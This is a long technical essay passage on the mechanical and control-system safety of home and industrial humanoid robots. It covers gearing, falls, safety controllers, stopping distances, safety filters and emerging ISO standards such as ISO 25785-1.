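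| | 10:1 | 22:1 (as built) | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected inertia | 0.012 kg m² | 0.058 kg m² | 1.19 kg m² |
| Mass the motor adds at the hand | 0.03 kg | 0.16 kg | 3.3 kg |
| Peak push at the hand | 136 N | 300 N | 1,360 N |
| Top speed of the hand | 16.9 m/s | 7.7 m/s | 1.7 m/s |

The motor adds a negligible 33 grams or so to the arm's effective mass with the 10:1 gear, but 3.3 kg with the 100:1 gear. If the arm has an effective mass of 3 kg without the motor, as in the chest example, the extra 3.3 kg lowers its permitted speed from 1.06 to 0.76 m/s. The 10:1 arm also squeezes with less force, and its peak push is just under the 140 N limit.

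The low-geared arm's top speed, however, is ten times higher. A high gear ratio itself limits speed, so the 100:1 arm cannot exceed 1.7 m/s whatever the software commands. A maker who switches to low gearing for safety loses that protection and has to limit speed some other way.

Real robots differ less than the table suggests, because a designer who chose a 100:1 gear would normally fit a smaller motor. Morgan and colleagues point out that, in theory, motors of equal mass have the same reflected inertia for a given output torque, whether they combine a wide rotor with a low gear ratio or a narrow rotor with a high one. But real gears add mass, inertia and friction, so low ratios are still better.

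In one test, a 1 kg pendulum swung into the wrists of two robots with different gearing. AthenaZero, which has 5:1 gears in its shoulder, had an effective mass of 0.83 kg and a peak impact force of 124 N. The Franka FR3, a commercial arm with gears of at least 80:1, had an effective mass of 3.3 kg and a peak force of 208 N. Gearing explains only part of the difference, because the FR3 also carries its motors along the arm, where they add to the moving mass.

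Companies sell arms like the FR3 as collaborative robots. According to Morgan and colleagues, these arms rely on programmed safeguards for safety, not on low inertia. Software can make an arm feel lighter by sensing a push and moving with it, but this typically reduces the motor's apparent inertia by a factor of only four to six. The software also cannot respond until contact has begun, so the arm's physical inertia determines the initial impact.

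Low gearing also makes a joint backdrivable, so it yields when someone pushes it. If a robot loses power while pinning a person against a bed rail, this may determine whether the person can get free. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025) proposes measuring backdrivability by having a tester move the joint slowly back and forth, up to 30° each way, while the motors only support the arm's weight. The tester then reports the torque that 95% of the readings stay below. Makers could easily publish this number, which would be more informative to a care home than the word "compliant".

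But a backdrivable arm, which yields when pushed, can also give way under a person's weight. If the power fails while the robot is helping someone stand, the arm may let them drop. A brake that locks the joint would prevent this, but it would also hold a pinned person in place. Low gearing also makes it harder to hold things still. AthenaZero cannot hold more than 2 kg at full reach for long because its motors overheat, and with a 1.8 kg load its hand ends up 12 mm off target on average. An error of that size matters when the robot is bringing a spoon to someone's mouth, though hardly when it is handing over a towel.

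### Springs and tendons

A designer who needs high gear ratios can put a spring between the gearbox and the limb. Engineers call this a series elastic actuator, and *Bipedal Humanoid Hardware Design* (2021) gives NASA's humanoid Valkyrie as an example. In a collision, the limb's own mass acts immediately, while the rotor's inertia acts more gradually as the spring compresses.

Springs also store energy, which a robot can release all at once. *Kick it with elasticity*, a study of robots playing football with people, concludes that robots need elastic joints both to soften collisions and to kick a ball as fast as a human player. *Optimally Controlling the Timing of Energy Transfer in Elastic Joints* (2023) describes an elastic arm as safer than a rigid one at the same speed, but also presents the springs as useful for explosive movements. Springs therefore protect people reliably only if something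 else limits the joint's speed. Morgan and colleagues add that soft springs can make an arm floppy and hard to control.

Tendons are cables that reduce an arm's moving mass by letting the motors sit near its base. Lens notes that the lighter arm can then use smaller motors and gears. Morgan and colleagues put even AthenaZero's hand motors in its torso, but friction in the long cables weakened its grip.

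### 1X's hands

1X combined tendons with low gearing in the hands it announced in July 2026. According to 1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026), motors in the forearm pull tendons through the wrist at ratios of about 5:1 to 15:1. At 15:1, the reflected inertia is only 225 times the rotor's own. Each hand, including the wrist, has 25 degrees of freedom, or independent movements. A fingertip can pull with up to 45 N, about the weight of a 4.6 kg object. In 1X's slow-motion footage, the fingers yield to a slap, a hammer blow and a closing drawer.

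1X says that these hands remove "the hardware ceiling" on what humanoids can do, and that a machine that learns by touch "had better be gentle by construction". These claims are compatible because limiting the force of an impact need not limit dexterity. Dexterity depends on the number of joints, their precision and the sense of touch, while impact force depends on mass, reflected inertia and speed. Low gearing improves dexterity and reduces impact force. At 100:1, friction in the gears masks small contact forces, whereas at 10:1 these forces can be measured at the motor, so the robot can monitor how hard it is gripping a wine glass. The examples of skill, such as sorting grapes and zipping a jacket, are 1X's own demonstrations, but the mechanical argument does not depend on them.

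The arm can still push hard even if the fingers yield. 1X gives the wrist a torque of 17.75 Nm, enough to push with nearly 180 N at the knuckles, about 10 cm away, if the arm behind it can brace. The hand can also hold objects that concentrate force. A force of 45 N spread over a fingertip is tolerable, but a knife needs only about 10 N at its tip to cause sharp pain. A hand that can use a screwdriver can probably use a knife, so as 1X makes its robots less clumsy, it also removes an accidental limit on the harm they can do.

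### Official thresholds for power, force and mass

Japan introduced safety rules for industrial robots in 1983 after a number of accidents. Saito, Hoshi and colleagues (2015) explain in *Global harmonization of safety regulations for the use of industrial robots* that the principle was to keep people away from robots in operation. The rules exempted small machines, defined as those whose largest motor had a rated output of 80 W or less, according to *産業用ロボット関連法規(抜粋)* (2018), the Japan Robot Association's summary of the law. For more powerful robots, employers had to put up a fence or take similar measures wherever contact with the robot could endanger a worker.

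The 80 W rule may have been a reasonable way to exempt small factory arms, but it would be a poor safety limit for a humanoid. Power is force multiplied by speed, so an 80 W motor can push with 150 N at about half a metre per second. Slides from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare pair these two figures, 150 N and 80 W, as an earlier rule of thumb. But with gears that slow it to 0.1 m/s, the same motor can push with 800 N, ignoring friction. The threshold also applies to each motor separately, so a humanoid with thirty 80 W motors would pass despite a total of 2.4 kW. And it refers to rated output, which a motor can briefly exceed.

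Since December 2013, people in Japan have been allowed to work beside stronger robots without a fence if a risk assessment finds no danger, or if the robot and its installation meet the ISO standards. *産業用ロボットと人との協働作業が可能となる安全基準を明確化しました* (Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, 2013) gives examples of what would count as safe. One is a robot whose structure, not its control system, keeps its force and energy below the values ISO was then preparing. Trapping is acceptably addressed if a person can be freed by human strength alone with the motors unpowered, which in practice means backdrivable joints. The ministry also tells employers to consider sharp parts and protrusions that could strike an eye.

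The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 goes further by defining a class of low-force robots. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, set out the conditions for Class I, which a robot must meet in full:

- The arm's moving parts have a mass of at most 10 kg.
- The tool moves at no more than 0.25 m/s.
- The arm can exert no more than 50 N.

These figures are the arm's maximums without its safety functions, so a maker cannot qualify a strong arm by limiting its speed and force in software. Even if all 10 kg moved at top speed, the energy would be about 0.3 J, a fifth of what the chest absorbs in the worked example. A force of 50 N is below the onset of pain for every body part in the Mainz study. Because of these limits, ISO accepts less reliable safety functions in Class I robots.

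NEO would fail every condition. Its hands can move at 32 times the speed limit, and an arm that can hold 8 kg must be able to exert at least 78 N. A moving base counts towards a robot's mass, so Ferraro and colleagues expect most mobile robots to fall into Class II, which covers everything that does not qualify for Class I. The standard's scope, given in ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes service, healthcare and consumer robots, so the classes would not apply to home robots anyway.

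A similar class for assistive robots could suit a table-mounted feeding arm, which needs little force and can move slowly. It would exclude any adult-sized humanoid and any robot strong enough to help a person stand. A Class I arm could still do serious damage if it held a knife.

### Falls and body size

A robot needs no motor power at all to fall on someone. The energy of the fall is the robot's mass times gravity times the distance its centre of mass drops. For an adult-sized humanoid, 0.8 m is a reasonable estimate of that distance:

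30 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.8 m ≈ 235 J

70 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.8 m ≈ 549 J

A blow to the chest at the permitted limit transfers about 1.6 J. Only part of a fall's energy would go into a person, and the robot would hit someone standing nearby before it had fallen far. Someone in bed or on the floor might absorb much more of that energy and could not step aside. Lowering the robot's mass reduces the energy of a fall but not its speed. If a robot as tall as NEO toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s.

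In *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026), the most common type of accident was a robot falling onto a person, with 18 of 126 recorded events, followed by blows from a robot's arm or torso, with 15. The lead is small, and the counts do not measure how often robots fall per hour of use, but they support treating falls as a main hazard of humanoids.

Padding can absorb some of the energy of an impact. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, tested a material that stays soft in normal movement and stiffens on impact. When they dropped a 5 kg weight from one metre onto a force sensor, a 12 mm layer of the material reduced the peak force by 87%. A 42 kg humanoid survived more than thirty falls with the padding but broke after one or two without it.

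The benefit to people is less clear. When the robot's arm hit a punching bag, the padding reduced the peak pressure by 59%, to 8.0 MPa (800 N/cm²). That is eight times the pressure that Ferraro and colleagues calculate for a Class I robot at its limit. So padding helps a great deal, but a padded humanoid can still hurt someone badly. Wang and colleagues have not yet established how well the material ages. They are sceptical of the alternatives because inflatable bodies are bulky and trap heat, and an airbag works only once.

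In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that a humanoid's legs make its falls more dangerous. Most current humanoids balance by using powerful motors to add energy to the legs when the robot starts to tip. If the robot recovers, its feet push that energy into the ground within a few hundred milliseconds. If it falls, the legs still have that energy and may swing into anyone nearby.

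Brooks thinks people underestimate this danger because they have stood next to half-sized humanoids and felt safe. Doubling a robot's length, width and height makes it eight times as heavy, and Brooks estimates that its legs need eight times the energy. A fall releases sixteen times the energy, because the centre of mass also drops twice as far. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot, and expects that such robots will not be approved for shared spaces until someone develops a safer way of walking.

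This scaling argument depends on the larger robot having the same construction as the smaller one. Digit 5, scaled down to NEO's height, would weigh about 103 kg, but NEO weighs 30 kg. A light design can therefore offset much of the effect of size, and a limit on mass would probably protect people better than a limit on height. A height limit would also stop the robot from reaching ordinary shelves. Brooks's point about energy in the legs still applies to light robots, though the amounts are smaller.

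Weaker leg motors would not solve the problem, because a robot that lacks the power to catch itself will fall more often. Springs in the legs could do some of the motors' work, as tendons do for muscles in people. A developer of Digit, replying to a question below Brooks's essay, wrote that earlier versions had fibreglass springs for this, and that motors can now imitate the springiness. The change has advantages for control, but it replaces a physical property of the leg with one that depends on software. A wheeled base avoids much of the difficulty. Brooks considers wheeled robots inherently safer, since a walking robot that loses power can fall on someone.

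### Arms that are both strong and fast

Robot arms have tended to be either strong and slow or fast and weak, which gave people some unplanned protection. Kim and colleagues designed the RAIPAL arm to be both strong and fast. Its upper-arm motors have 22:1 gears for strength, and its forearm motors have 7.33:1 gears for speed. A linkage in the elbow gives more torque when the arm is bent and more speed when it is straight. In separate tests, the 8.9 kg arm handled a 20 kg load for a minute and reached 20.6 m/s (74 km/h) at its end, more than two and a half times the top speed of NEO's hands. When it hammered nails, the arm alone delivered about 32 J per blow, twenty times the energy permitted for a blow to the chest.

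Kim and colleagues based their minimum targets on measurements of men, setting them at roughly the level that one man in six exceeds. The arm exceeds nearly all of them. Its joints are also fairly backdrivable, with low reflected inertia for their strength. These features soften contact in 1X's hands, but here they are part of an arm that can throw like an athlete. AthenaZero has the same combination and has thrown a tennis ball at 30.8 m/s. Neither is a commercial product, but they suggest that makers of future humanoids will be able to combine strength and speed, and that any limit on the combination will have to be deliberate.

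For an assistive robot, that choice should be fairly easy. Helping a person out of a chair takes more force than lifting RAIPAL's 20 kg payload, but nothing in care work requires a hand to move at 20 m/s. A maker could keep the strong motors but run them at a lower voltage, which would leave most of the torque and reduce the top speed even if the software failed. The arm could still crush someone, so it would also need a force limit that distinguishes lifting from squeezing, which motors and gears cannot provide.

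## Enforcing limits with safety controllers, and stopping a robot that must balance

The limits set by a robot's motors and gears are the same whether or not anyone is nearby. A limit that tightens when someone approaches needs sensors and a controller that acts on their readings even if the AI is wrong. Engineers have built such controllers for factory machines for decades, mostly on the assumption that a machine is safe once its power is off. This assumption fails for a two-legged robot, which can fall over when it loses power.

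### How a separate controller overrules the AI

On Digit, the AI and the motion controller run on the main computer. Agility Robotics added a safety PLC (programmable logic controller), a small industrial computer with its own program, to step in when the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. The PLC compares a few measurements with fixed limits many times a second and triggers a stop if one is too high, but it does not plan or correct movements.

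The PLC can override the main computer because it acts closer to the motors. Industrial motor drives commonly have a separate safety input that blocks the current to the motor, and while the block is on, no command from the AI can produce torque. The messages between the PLC and the drives also need protection. Digit uses the FailSafe over EtherCAT protocol, in which each message carries a checksum and the receiving device goes to its safe state if a valid message does not arrive on time.

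Engineers grade such functions by performance level, from a (the weakest) to e, under the machinery standard ISO 13849. In March 2025 Agility Robotics reported level d for the functions on Digit's PLC. Level d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours, meaning a failure that leaves the function unable to act when needed.

One failure in a million hours is about one in 114 years for a single robot running continuously. A fleet of 10,000 home robots, each working four hours a day, would run for 14.6 million hours a year. If the robots only just met level d, the fleet could have about 15 dangerous failures a year. Few of these would injure anyone, because an injury would also require the AI to make a serious mistake near a person before anyone noticed the fault.

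Designers usually reach level d through redundancy. Two channels measure the same thing, such as a joint's speed, and the robot stops if they disagree. Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the comparison reveals any single fault within an hour. Separate faults would then disable both channels only about once in 50 million hours. But if even 2% of faults, such as a shared power surge or programming error, disable both channels at once, these alone would cause a failure once in 500,000 hours, which is a hundred times as often and too often for level d. A second sensor therefore adds little protection if it shares a power supply and a program with the first.

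### Monitoring speed, force, load and place

A speed monitor reacts only after the speed has passed its threshold, so the maker must set the threshold below the true limit. If an arm can accelerate at 20 m/s² and the monitor needs 20 milliseconds to detect the excess and act, the arm can gain 0.4 m/s in that time. To keep the arm from exceeding 1.06 m/s, the limit for a blow to the chest in the earlier example, the monitor has to trip at 0.66 m/s. Makers therefore benefit from faster monitors, which let the robot work closer to its limit.

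Hand speed is harder to monitor on a walking robot than on an arm bolted to a bench. When NEO walks at 1.4 m/s with its arms still, its hands pass people at 1.4 m/s even though the measured speed of every arm joint is zero. The monitor has to add the speed of the body, which the robot can only estimate from its leg joints and motion sensors, and that estimate is wrong if a foot slips.

A force monitor compares the torque each joint is producing with the torque the movement should need. Any difference suggests that the arm is pressing on something. But the expected torque depends on the weight of whatever the robot is holding. If the software assumes an empty hand and the hand holds 8 kg, the estimated force is off by 78 N, more than half the 140 N limit for squeezing a person's chest.

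A robot can estimate its load by holding the object still and reading the shoulder torque. With the hand 60 cm from the shoulder, an error of 2 Nm in that reading shifts the estimate by about 0.34 kg, which is accurate enough for choosing a speed. Because the robot must pick the object up before it can weigh it, it should start every lift as slowly as the heaviest permitted load requires. The robot can also mistake a person leaning on the arm for extra load, since the two have similar effects on the torque reading.

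That ambiguity matters most for assistive robots, since shoulder torque alone cannot show whether the arm is lifting a person or crushing one. Touch sensors in the robot's covering might help distinguish the two. Pagliarani and colleagues report that learned tactile features can help tell intended contact from a collision. A maker would still find it difficult to assign a performance level to a learned classifier.

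Zone limits depend on the robot having information about where it is and who else is there. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of the safety company FORT Robotics, proposes a site-wide controller. A robot would need this controller's permission to enter an area and would have to slow down whenever the area became crowded. His company sells such systems. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes its partnership with Agility on Digit 5, which gives the robot information from beyond its own sensors and gives a manager a pendant for stopping a robot from a distance. A warehouse can install fixed sensors and train its staff to carry pendants, but few families would do either.

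### Detecting people reliably

Simple sensors are enough to monitor speed and force, but a monitor that reacts to people has to detect them first. Warehouse carts often use safety-rated laser scanners, which sweep a flat plane near the floor and stop the cart if anything enters it. The scanner doesn't need to recognise a person, because the cart's job doesn't require it to approach anything. A humanoid reaching across a counter needs three-dimensional sensing that can distinguish an arm from a loaf of bread.

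Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, said at a trade show covered by Tech Briefs (2025) that mobile carts stay safe by avoiding contact, whereas a humanoid is valuable because it touches things. Wise listed seven problems that the industry had to solve before humanoids could leave their enclosures, including human detection, payload control and the choice of safety response.

Digit 5 runs its human detection on an NVIDIA computer called IGX Thor, using data from several kinds of sensor. This puts AI back into the safety function, which engineers had kept simple so that they could calculate its failure rate. Agility Robotics wants makers who use AI this way to measure how often it fails and why, and to keep monitoring it in service for conditions that nobody foresaw during development. The company is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification for AI in safety functions.

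A maker would need about three million hours of testing without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a detector misses people less than once in a million hours. Agility's robots have run for a little over 65,000 hours in total. Recorded video and simulation can add many more hours, but a thousand images of the same worker in the same aisle provide little evidence that the detector would notice a toddler under a table. Combining sensors that fail in different ways, such as cameras and radar, is probably a more realistic way to achieve a high rating.

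### How far away a robot must start to stop

Once the robot has detected someone, it must be able to stop before they meet. Engineers calculate the required distance by adding up how far each of them travels in the meantime:

*S* = *v*_h(*t*_r + *t*_s) + *v*_r*t*_r + ½*v*_r*t*_s + margins

Here *v*_h is the person's speed, *v*_r is the robot's, *t*_r is the robot's reaction time and *t*_s is the time it takes to stop once it starts braking. The person keeps walking throughout. The robot keeps moving at *v*_r while it reacts. If it then brakes evenly, it covers half the distance it would have covered at *v*_r in the same time.

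Safety engineers usually assume that a person walks at 1.6 m/s. If a robot moving at 1.0 m/s takes 0.1 s to react and another 0.5 s to stop, the person covers 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 m in that time. The robot covers 0.10 m while reacting and 0.25 m while braking, which brings the total to 1.31 m. If the robot needs 1.5 s to stop, the total rises to 3.41 m.

| Case (reaction time 0.1 s) | Stopping time | Person travels | Robot travels | Distance before margins |
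|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot at 1.0 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.96 m | 0.35 m | 1.31 m |
| Robot at 1.0 m/s | 1.5 s | 2.56 m | 0.85 m | 3.41 m |
| Robot at 1.4 m/s, NEO's walking speed | 1.5 s | 2.56 m | 1.19 m | 3.75 m |
| Robot at 1.0 m/s, person with a walking frame at 0.5 m/s | 1.5 s | 0.80 m | 0.85 m | 1.65 m |
| Robot at 1.0 m/s, child running at 3 m/s | 1.5 s | 4.80 m | 0.85 m | 5.65 m |
| Slow arm at 0.25 m/s | 0.125 s | 0.36 m | 0.04 m | 0.40 m |

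The person's movement accounts for three-quarters of the 3.41 m, so slowing the robot helps little unless it also shortens the stopping time. An arm on a fixed base can do this easily. If it stops from 1.0 m/s in half a second, it stops from 0.25 m/s in an eighth of a second and needs only 0.40 m. A walking robot gains less because, even at low speed, it still has to finish its step and regain its balance.

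The margins account for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are, and for people reaching out. Adding a common allowance of 0.85 m for an outstretched arm brings the two main results to about 2.2 m and 4.3 m.

In a kitchen of 3 m by 4 m, which is 5 m from corner to corner, a robot that needs 3.4 m plus margins would have to stand still almost whenever anyone else was in the room. If it could stop in half a second, it could work at one end while someone cooked at the other, but it could not share a counter with them. Doorways are worse, because a person coming through one may be only a metre away when the robot's cameras first detect them. Designing for a resident who walks slowly would shorten the required distance, but it would then be too short if a grandchild ran towards the robot.

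Distance rules therefore suit a warehouse much better than a home. A home robot could use them to decide when it may move fast. When someone comes within the set distance, it would have to slow to a speed at which a collision is tolerable, such as the 0.43 m/s calculated earlier for a 30 kg robot walking into someone's chest. It would then be slow for much of the day, which is acceptable for fetching a cup of tea but a serious drawback for doing a whole load of laundry.

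### Safety filters

An emergency stop is a crude response to a hand that is moving slightly too fast. A safety filter is software that alters a commanded movement as little as possible to keep it within a limit. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula *h*(*x*) that takes the current state of the robot and its surroundings, *x*, and gives a number that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the limit. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

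d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The condition lets *h* shrink quickly while it is large but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. If *h* starts positive, it can never fall faster than an exponential decay, and an exponential decay never reaches zero. The robot therefore never crosses the limit, provided the condition holds at every moment.

Suppose a hand is moving straight towards a person who is standing still, and the maker wants it to stay at least 0.3 m away. If the gap is *x*, then *h* = *x* − 0.3. The gap shrinks at the speed of the hand, *v*, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v*, and the condition becomes

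*v* ≤ *α*(*x* − 0.3)

With *α* = 2 per second, the hand may move at up to 2 m/s when the gap is 1.3 m, 1 m/s when it is 0.8 m and 0.2 m/s when it is 0.4 m. If the AI commands a steady 1 m/s, the filter does nothing until the gap is 0.8 m, which puts the hand 0.5 m from the limit, and then slows it smoothly. Full braking at 2 m/s² could wait until the hand was 0.25 m from the limit. Because the filter starts earlier, the hand moves a little slower but stops more gently.

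In more than one dimension, the filter chooses the permitted command nearest to the AI's command. Suppose the AI commands the hand to move diagonally at 1 m/s, which would bring it towards the person at 0.71 m/s and sideways at 0.71 m/s. With a gap of 0.4 m, the filter cuts the approach speed to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the hand can still reach the shelf beside the person. Finding the nearest permitted command is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve hundreds of times a second.

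Aaron Ames's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology put a filter of this kind, called SHIELD, on a Unitree G1 humanoid in 2025. A learned controller made the robot walk, and the filter adjusted the controller's commands to steer the robot around obstacles indoors and outdoors. Nobody had an exact model of how the learned controller would respond, so the researchers fitted an approximate model to recordings of the real robot, including its random variation. They could therefore guarantee only a probability of staying safe. Avoiding obstacles is also easier than working beside a person who may reach for the same object.

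A filter's guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. Pagliarani and colleagues list four: an accurate model, the ability to observe what matters, enough computing speed, and motors strong enough to carry out the correction. All four can fail in the example above. If the camera overestimates the gap by 10 cm, the hand stops 20 cm from the person instead of 30, and if the camera misses the person, the filter does nothing.

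A person moving towards the robot can require it to move in ways it can't. If someone walks towards the hand at 1.6 m/s, the condition becomes *v* ≤ 2(*x* − 0.3) − 1.6. The hand must stop when the gap is 1.1 m and retreat at any smaller gap. At 0.3 m it must retreat at 1.6 m/s. A robot with its back to a kitchen counter cannot do that, so no command it can carry out satisfies the condition.

Makers can reduce such failures by training the AI to stay within the same limits. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a filter that acts only at the boundary may intervene abruptly, or have no permitted command left, if the planner above it keeps proposing unsafe movements. A rated speed monitor beneath the filter also makes sense, because the filter usually runs on the same kind of complex computer as the AI and can crash with it.

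### Switching to a simpler controller

When no permitted command exists, or the robot has lost track of the person, the robot needs a fallback. In one established design, it carries a capable but unproven controller for normal work and a simple, well-tested one for recovery. A monitor switches to the recovery controller while that controller can still bring the robot to safety. An arm moving at 1 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 0.25 m to stop, so the monitor must switch at least 0.25 m before the limit, or 0.35 m if the switch takes a tenth of a second.

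Pagliarani and colleagues would also base the switch on uncertainty. The robot would make a pessimistic estimate of its safety margin, which the true margin should fall below in only a small fraction of trials. If no available action kept that estimate above zero, the robot would use the fallback. The maker would have to check the predicted fraction against real trials, including ones with poor light and hidden people.

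An arm on a fixed base can simply brake and hold still as its fallback. A humanoid's fallback has to keep the robot upright, so it needs a working model of the whole body and its dozens of joints, which makes it about as complicated as the motion controller it replaces. If the normal balance controller is a neural network, as it is on Digit, the maker must either write a conventional controller as a backup or find a way to rate the network for safety. This is a major reason legged robots are hard to certify.

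### Why cutting the power is dangerous

Machine safety standards divide stops into three categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered while they bring the machine to rest, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop brings the machine to rest and leaves the power on.

Category 0 is the traditional emergency stop because it works even if every computer in the machine has failed. It suits a robot arm with brakes on its joints. A two-legged robot stays up only by making constant small corrections, and Bivans warns in Machine Design that the fall after a category 0 stop may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted it. A rigid robot with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor, leaning by one degree when the power is cut, would be leaning by 30 degrees about 1.2 seconds later. A robot with low gearing in its legs would fall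 sooner because its knees would buckle.

An earlier version of Agility Robotics' humanoid robot Digit had an external safety controller, and the company says the robot would fall if it lost communication with the controller. Agility moved the controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which also acts when communication is lost. During this stop, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

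### Stepping to a halt, crouching and falling

A walking robot can stop by stepping. It has to place a foot far enough ahead to absorb its forward motion, and for a simple model of walking this distance is

*d* = *v*√(*z*/*g*)

where *z* is the height of the centre of mass and *g* is gravity. At 1.0 m/s and a height of 0.9 m, the foot must land 0.30 m ahead of the centre of mass. At NEO's walking speed of 1.4 m/s it must land 0.42 m ahead. The robot therefore moves towards whatever is in front of it while it stops, and it needs a clear patch of floor to step on. If a foot is already in the air, that foot must come down first, and the robot may need another step to settle. This is why a stop of 1.5 seconds is more realistic for a humanoid than the half second an arm might manage.

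A robot that steps to a halt is still standing, so it still needs power and can still fall. It can instead crouch or kneel to lower itself. Once it rests on its knees or sits on the floor, it no longer needs to balance and the controller can cut the power. Lowering the robot also reduces the energy of a fall. If a 129 kg robot such as Digit 5 lowered its centre of mass until it could drop only another 0.3 m, that energy would decrease from about 1,010 J to about 380 J.

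Crouching takes time, though, and the robot needs space for its knees. It can come down on a foot, a cat or a child's hand. Once crouched, the robot is a heavy obstacle that could block someone in a wheelchair in a narrow corridor.

A controlled fall is the last resort, for when the robot has already lost its balance. In the second or so before impact, it can bend its knees to lower its centre of mass and turn so that it lands away from people. This requires power, working sensors and clear space to fall into, which a kitchen may not have. A controlled fall should be better than an uncontrolled one, but makers should not count on it to make a category 0 stop acceptable near people.

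A sensible design has the robot step to a halt, kneel, and then cut power, trying a controlled fall only if it loses balance along the way. All of these steps depend on the balance controller, which may be the part that has failed. A category 1 stop works well when the AI makes a bad decision but poorly when a leg motor breaks or the battery dies, so low mass and soft padding still matter for those failures.

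None of these stops is safe if the robot is supporting a person. Cutting the power drops the person, stepping moves their support away, and kneeling drags them down. Holding still with the power on is better for a few seconds, but the person may be halfway out of a chair and unable to stay there. The best response may be to lower them back into the seat, which is closer to continuing the task than to stopping. A robot that lifts people would do better with a wide wheeled base and brakes that a carer can release by hand.

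### The draft standard for balancing robots

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering society IEEE, calls stability the most significant technical and safety barrier to using humanoids. Most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. The average humanoid in the group's data weighs 66 kg, and the report warns that a humanoid that fails could trap a pet, a toddler or an old person beneath it.

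No existing standard covers the problem, according to *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a notice of a proposed new standard from the British standards body BSI. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless trucks, excludes balancing robots. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not apply to industrial sites.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It covers industrial mobile robots with what ISO calls "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots, with or without arms. ISO 25785-1 deals with their significant hazards in intended use and in misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. A planned second part will cover integrating the robots into a particular workplace.

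The draft standard covers only workplaces closed to the public, so it excludes homes. It also excludes medical and rehabilitation robots, exoskeletons, robots that people ride, and robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. A humanoid that a person always steers remotely would therefore fall outside the standard, even in a factory. The draft also leaves out hazards from extreme climates and from dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal.

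By June 2026 the document had reached stage 30.20, at which ISO's technical committee studies and comments on a committee draft. The next version needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote, and a final draft then goes to a confirmation vote (ISO, 2026). *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by working group participant Novanta, gives a three-year timetable starting in July 2025, which points to publication around mid-2028. A European version is also under way, and DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* lists its start date as 9 January 2026.

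An equivalent for people at home will take longer. ISO has a separate working draft, ISO 25874, of safety requirements common to industrial and service robots. The draft notes that people of any age or ability may use service robots. But a working draft comes before a committee draft, and common requirements are unlikely to specify in detail how a humanoid should stop beside a bed.

### Humanoids without a fence

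At the same trade show in May 2025, Wise said there were "zero" humanoids that were cooperatively safe. Wise uses "cooperative safety" to mean that a person and a robot can be in the same place without touching the same things. Collaborative safety, which is harder, would let both handle the same object at once. McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* describes how a cooperatively safe robot in an aisle should recognise that the thing ahead is a person and not a pillar, then power off parts of itself. A humanoid could cut the power to its arms, which makes them harmless unless they are holding something, but keep its legs running so that it stays up.

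Digit 5, which Agility announced on 15 September 2026, is the most developed attempt so far. The robot can stop, sit down or steer round a person. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, told Ars Technica that the response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected". *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner. Kneeling is a reasonable choice when a person appears suddenly and close by. Claims Journal reports that lights and sounds warn people when the robot is about to move.

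The evidence for Digit 5 is still mostly Agility's own description. The company's robots work at nine customer sites, but these are earlier models that stay behind barriers, so Agility has little or no record of operating robots among people. Pearl (2026), in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*, notes that an earlier Digit apparently passed a safety inspection that Agility calls "OSHA-recognized", after the American workplace safety agency, but that robot also belonged to the generation that works behind barriers. The useful measurements would be how long Digit 5 takes to kneel, how often it fails to detect a person, and how often it stops when nobody is there. The first customers should be able to measure these in 2027.

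In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) reports that Boston Dynamics and 1X are moving in the same direction as Agility, and expects humanoids to leave their enclosures within 18 months. That would be before ISO 25785-1 is due to be published. Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, interviewed for the article, thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car makers in collecting and learning from unexpected events. iMerit sells data services, so Cass has an interest in that conclusion, but homes contain more clutter, hidden objects and unpredictable movement than warehouse aisles.

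1X is putting its NEO robot into homes without first working through Agility's stages. NEO can't keep people 3 m away in a flat, and 1X appears to rely mainly on the robot's light, soft body to make contact tolerable. This approach is probably the better starting point for a home, because a robot that kneels whenever a person comes near couldn't help anyone out of bed, although it could restock a care home's linen cupboard at night.

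## Limiting which tasks a robot will accept

NEO's light, soft body does not make a mug of boiling water safer. In 2025, 1X's response was to exclude such objects. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the Wall Street Journal that NEO could not pick up anything hot, sharp or too heavy, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*.

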